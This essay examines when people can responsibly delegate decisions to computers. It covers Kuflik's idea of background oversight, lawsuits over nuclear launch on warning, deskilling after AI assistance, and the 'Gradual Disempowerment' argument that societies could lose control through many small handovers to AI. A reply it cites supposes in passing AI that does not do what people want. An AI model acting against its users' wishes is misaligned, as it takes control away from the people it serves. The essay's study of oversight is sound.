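In *Computers in control* (1999), Arthur Kuflik asks when it is rational to hand authority to a computer and when it is irresponsible. He separates six meanings of "responsible", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists in *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. A computer can be responsible in the sense of causing a result, as a storm can, or in the sense of having a job to do, as a thermostat does. Kuflik asks how much of a job morally accountable people could responsibly give to a computer without keeping the duty to oversee it.

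He answers that people can reasonably defer to an expert, human or machine, as long as they keep what he calls "background-oversight" responsibility. They must check from time to time whether the expert is still doing what they authorised it to do, and be prepared to withdraw its authority if it isn't. A patient who takes the dose her doctor prescribes is deferring to him. If she gets steadily worse and never considers seeing another doctor, she has abdicated her responsibility for oversight.

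Kuflik's test separates overriding single decisions from reviewing the whole arrangement, which helps with a case Moor raised. Moor rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions people can't override. He imagined that computer-driven cars saved many lives and that accidents soared whenever people took the wheel. In that case, he concluded, it might be better to prevent people from taking it. Kuflik's test could allow this, provided that a regulator kept studying the accident figures and could take the cars off the road. The philosopher John Ladd was stricter. He thought people must remain able to take back control wherever a computer error might be disastrous.

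Periodic review also avoids some of the problems with human supervision, since the reviewers don't have to catch a mistake within seconds. But it only works if there are results to review and time to act on them. A government could review a benefits program every year. A program that launches missiles might have no results for decades, and after the first one there might be no government left to review it.

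Kuflik adds that who does something can matter, as well as how well it turns out. Few people would want a machine to choose a present for a close friend or solve their crossword, however good it was. Governing may be partly like this. If people value deciding together whether to go to war or how to treat refugees, they would lose something by leaving those decisions to a program, even one that always chose well. Hardly anyone feels this way about the timing of traffic lights, so this is a reason for people to keep some decisions, but not all, for themselves.

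### The passenger and the citizen

An air passenger has more choice than someone subject to a society-wide program. She bought a ticket and could often have taken a train or stayed at home. If she is injured on an international flight, the Montreal Convention of 1999 generally makes the airline pay her proven losses up to about $200,000, even if it was not at fault. The airline is generally liable for losses above that amount too, unless it can show that it wasn't negligent. This gives airlines and their insurers a financial reason to care about safety.

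An airline passenger's consent to the autopilot is weaker than it seems. She has probably never read anything about it, someone who lives on a remote island may have no other way to reach a hospital, and the people under the flight path never consented at all. But airlines know that passengers as a group can stop flying with an airline that frightens them.

A citizen can't choose a different government to tax her without moving abroad. She can sue, but governments often have legal protections that companies lack, and the victims of Robodebt waited years for compensation. Moor observes that "one cannot sue a computer," so the citizen also needs a person or an office to sue. The encyclopedia describes how hard it can be to identify that person. Many people built the system, nobody wrote all of it, and everyone can blame the machine because it acted last before the harm.

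Lack of individual consent can't by itself make government by machine illegitimate, since nobody individually agreed to government by people either. Someone who voted against the winning party still has to pay its taxes. In exchange, she gets a fair say, a way to challenge what the government does to her, and a chance to replace it. The comparison with the passenger therefore suggests asking whether citizens would keep these protections under any given delegation. For nuclear weapons the answer is worse still, because most of the people who would die live in other countries and have no vote in the one making the decision.

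### Taking launch on warning to court

In the 1980s Clifford Johnson, who managed computers at Stanford University, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger to challenge one delegation, launch on warning in peacetime. He later raised the same issue in "Can a Computer Declare War?" (1985), an article for the RISKS Forum, an online digest about the dangers of computers.

A district court dismissed the case in 1984. At a hearing in the United States Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1985), Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, gave two reasons why the policy was unconstitutional. First, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a launch in peacetime would start a war before Congress could meet. Second, the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and the policy gave his power to a computer and removed his discretion. When a judge asked whether Congress could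 cure the problem by approving the policy, Brisson said approval would answer only the first objection. On her view, there are powers a president may not give to a machine even if Congress agrees.

The government's lawyer, John Penrose, argued that military policy belonged to the president and Congress, which had paid for the system, and that courts had no standard for judging it. He said the issue was not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision," the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens. The judges pressed both sides. One described Johnson's theory as a war that could start "without any decision being made by anyone," while another suggested that being able to respond quickly might deter an attack.

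The judges also asked whether the policy existed. Brisson said that it did, then that the government openly threatened it, and then that she might need to amend the complaint. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reports that the appeals court upheld the dismissal because it found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts do not give advisory opinions. The district court had instead rejected the case because it raised political issues.

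That ruling looks strange beside documents posted by the National Security Archive (2019), which describe launch on warning as a feature of American nuclear strategy since the late 1970s that successive administrations kept despite criticism. But the judges could rule only on what was in front of them. Johnson's claim that the computer had the president's power was probably too strong, because a plan that gives the president the option to launch doesn't make a computer launch. Still, citizens can't challenge what the government has delegated if they can't find out what it is, so the secrecy that Danaher set aside is also a problem for accountability.

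A second suit also failed in the same appeals court in 1988, in an opinion by Judge Beezer. No court decided whether the Constitution allows a president to rely on launch on warning, so the question was left to the officials whose policy it was.

### Taking the power back

Kuflik's test, and most of the safeguards in the comparison with central banks, depend on being able to end a delegation. A parliament can always repeal the law that delegates a decision, but by then there may be no one able to do the work.

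Suppose a ministry has 300 people who know how to set benefit rates, and it stops training new ones when it adopts a program to do the work. If a tenth of them leave each year, about 105 remain after ten years and 36 after twenty, and those 36 haven't set a rate for two decades. In a related warning, Kuflik said that people become more fallible if they rely on programs so much that they lose touch with the experience behind the programs' design.

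Skills may fade much faster than that. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% a few months afterward. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients might explain part of the fall. The result is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and did this work every week.

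A government that loses its experts also loses its means of judging the program. The best reason to delegate was that the program did better than people, but after twenty years there may be no experts left to compare it with. If the program gets worse, officials may not notice, and if they do, they may reasonably think that switching it off would be worse. Either way, they would have the formal power to dismiss it but little practical ability to do so. Moor foresaw a simpler version of the problem, in which economic incentives discourage people from asking whether the computer is competent and why they should use it.

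Governments could prevent some of this at a modest cost. A benefits office could send 5% of claims, chosen at random, to human officials, so that the officials stayed in practice and the office could keep comparing their decisions with the program's. Parliament could also make the program's authority expire every five years unless members voted to renew it. Neither measure would help much with a financial crisis, because there are too few crises for anyone to practise on.

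### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply this worry to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose control over their future through a long series of handovers to AI that each seemed sensible, even if no AI system seized power.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did all these jobs, a government could collect its revenue from AI companies and enforce its laws without much help from its citizens, so it would have less reason to listen to them. These changes could reinforce each other. For example, companies that ran on AI could use their wealth to win laws that favoured more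 automation. A company or country that refused to automate might fall behind the others.

Some critics doubt that this could happen if AI systems did what their users wanted. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made this objection when the paper appeared. People with loyal AI advisers could ask them to watch for a loss of influence and suggest ways to prevent it, and voters and shareholders would still have their legal rights. On this view, the real danger is AI that doesn't do what people want, or a small group that uses obedient AI against everyone else.

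This reply is strong where one person or government can act alone, but weaker where people are competing. Two countries might both get excellent advice that they would be better off keeping human officers in charge of their armies, and each might still automate because it expected the other to. Countries have sometimes escaped such races by treaty, but each side has to be able to check that the other is complying, which is much harder for software than for missiles.

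Oil states are the closest historical test of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. Many political scientists have argued that governments with oil money can ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* and did not find that relying on oil or minerals made them less democratic. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they can't show what would happen to a government that needed neither. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and it remained one. That is a reason to keep such institutions active and capable before handing much of their work to machines.
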